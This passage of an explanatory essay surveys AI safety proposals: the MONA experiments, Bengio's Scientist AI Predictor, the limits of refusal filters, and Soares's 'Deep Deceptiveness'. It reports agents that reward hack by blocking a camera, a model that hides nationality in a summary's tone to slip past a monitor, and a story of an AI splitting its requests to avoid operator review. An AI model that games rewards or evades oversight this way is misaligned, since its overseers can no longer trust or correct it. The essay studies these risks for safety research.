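In the third task, a simple agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole on a grid. A camera pointed at the hole ended the game once a block went in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera's view with one block so that they could push in both, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a range of planning lengths at which it succeeded without cheating.

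Approval works only if it doesn't depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, the overseer based its approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who waits to see whether a plan works can therefore reward a trick without recognising it.

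MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA agents can do better than people, since recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one, but they will usually earn less reward than agents with ordinary training. For this reason, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could usually detect and correct.

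The experiments are encouraging but small. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three tasks to make cheating possible. In longer tasks, someone has to decide how much counts as one step. If a step is too large, the agent can do something dangerous within it. Very small steps avoid this but give the overseer many more to judge.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

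Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2025, goes further and is meant to have no goals at all. According to *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero wants to increase the intelligence and limit the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that an AI system would be safe if it knew causes and effects but were kept from acting on them. The system's core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer questions about interventions and predict how a liar will behave and how people will react to its own answers. The aim is to keep it from choosing its answers to cause those reactions.

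The developers would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims, to make the Predictor less likely to imitate people. If a salesman wrote that an investment is safe, the data would record that he wrote this, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether it is true. The Predictor would then try to explain lies instead of copying them.

Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The training data are fixed in advance, and developers may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after people used them. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail and a forecast that it will survive would each come true because of how depositors reacted. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to steer events towards whichever outcome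 it could predict more reliably. The Predictor would estimate what would follow each announcement, and a separate program would choose which announcement to make, using rules that people can inspect.

That program also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates how likely a proposed answer or action is to cause a specified harm, and the system withholds it if the risk is too high.

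A Predictor might still acquire a hidden goal by accident and help a harmful plan past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor:

probability ≤ R × C

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of a trained Predictor being dangerous would be at most one in a million.

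The researchers argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor has to underestimate harm in many answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail misses 20 warning signs, and it has a 10% chance of missing each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But if a single misunderstanding would cause all of them, the chance is one in ten. Neural networks often make many related mistakes for one reason, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how often this happens. The researchers argue that both R and C should be small, but they have not measured either.

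Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has slanted the data or the Predictor's starting assumptions, and that training is consequence-invariant, which is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but do not provide a finished method. Their argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or dangers for which the training data contain no evidence.

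They also acknowledge that people could build the Predictor into an agent, such as a program that searches for the message most likely to get money out of a lonely pensioner. A guardrail might block the message, but only if whoever runs the program has left the guardrail in place. Scientist AI is thus meant to keep a system from developing its own reasons to deceive, but it does not withhold causal reasoning from the people who use it.

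### Refusing to answer

Training a model to refuse causal questions, or filtering its answers, does not stop it from acting on its own predictions. In the loan experiment, the model trained in the ordinary way almost never mentioned nationality, yet nationality changed its decisions. The monitor was probably not the reason for this silence, because in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. A filter on a model's statements could therefore detect nothing while the model kept using the information the filter was meant to block.

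Refusals can also fail against people who want help with manipulation, if they rephrase the question.

### Deception from ordinary thoughts

A developer might try to train a system not to think about deceiving people. Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that a sufficiently capable system could still arrive at deception by combining thoughts that are harmless and useful on their own.

Soares tells a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its operators review long or unusual instructions, which causes delays. Training has taught the AI to drop any thought about avoiding this review, so it sees only an unexplained pattern of delays. It investigates and finds that delays depend on the length and novelty of a request and on which operators are working. When its reasoning keeps stalling, it tries a technique that has helped before and translates the problem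 into an abstract network of points and connections. A search of the network produces a plan to send a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. The plan gets around the operators' review, and the AI found it without having any thought that its training would have blocked.

Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, but argues that the problem it illustrates is general. If deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find ways to exploit it. Training the AI to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts does not change this fact, and training it never to look at a problem from another angle would make it much less capable.

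The story is also a problem for LCDT. Once the operators have become points in an abstract network, they may no longer be labeled as agents, so the AI would have no links to cut. MONA is less vulnerable because it changes the AI's incentives instead of restricting its thoughts. If the overseer approves each request without waiting to see the results, the small requests earn no extra reward for helping the long one pass review. This is close to one of the two solutions Soares considers possible, which is to make it false that deception would help. The other is to understand the AI's thinking well enough to notice when harmless thoughts are combining into a deceptive plan.

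Mark Xu, then at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, objected that researchers who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that the difficulty is getting an AI to care about reporting its reasoning, even if it understands that reasoning well. Xu also asked why an AI would find such an elaborate way round its training before a more mundane one. A later reviewer found the post very influential but thought its argument needed developing with less reliance on stories.

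Other commenters argued that honesty could become one of the AI's own goals. It would then use its full intelligence to spot and avoid plans that might mislead people, just as it does to reach its other goals. The objection is that penalties may teach only a reflex, which the AI will later treat as an obstacle. One supporter agreed that nobody yet knows how to turn penalties into a stable goal.

Commenters also disagreed about whether honesty is too vague to teach. One pointed out that language models learned to write poetry without anyone defining it. Another replied that a slightly wrong idea of poetry is harmless, but a capable system with a slightly wrong idea of deception could do serious damage in the cases it misjudges.

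The most promising reply is that deception is a relation between a system and the people it deals with, so a system could predict when an action would mislead someone and avoid it like any other bad result. The AI in the story would predict what its operators would believe after a dozen small requests and check whether that belief would be true. This defence requires the ability to predict how people respond.
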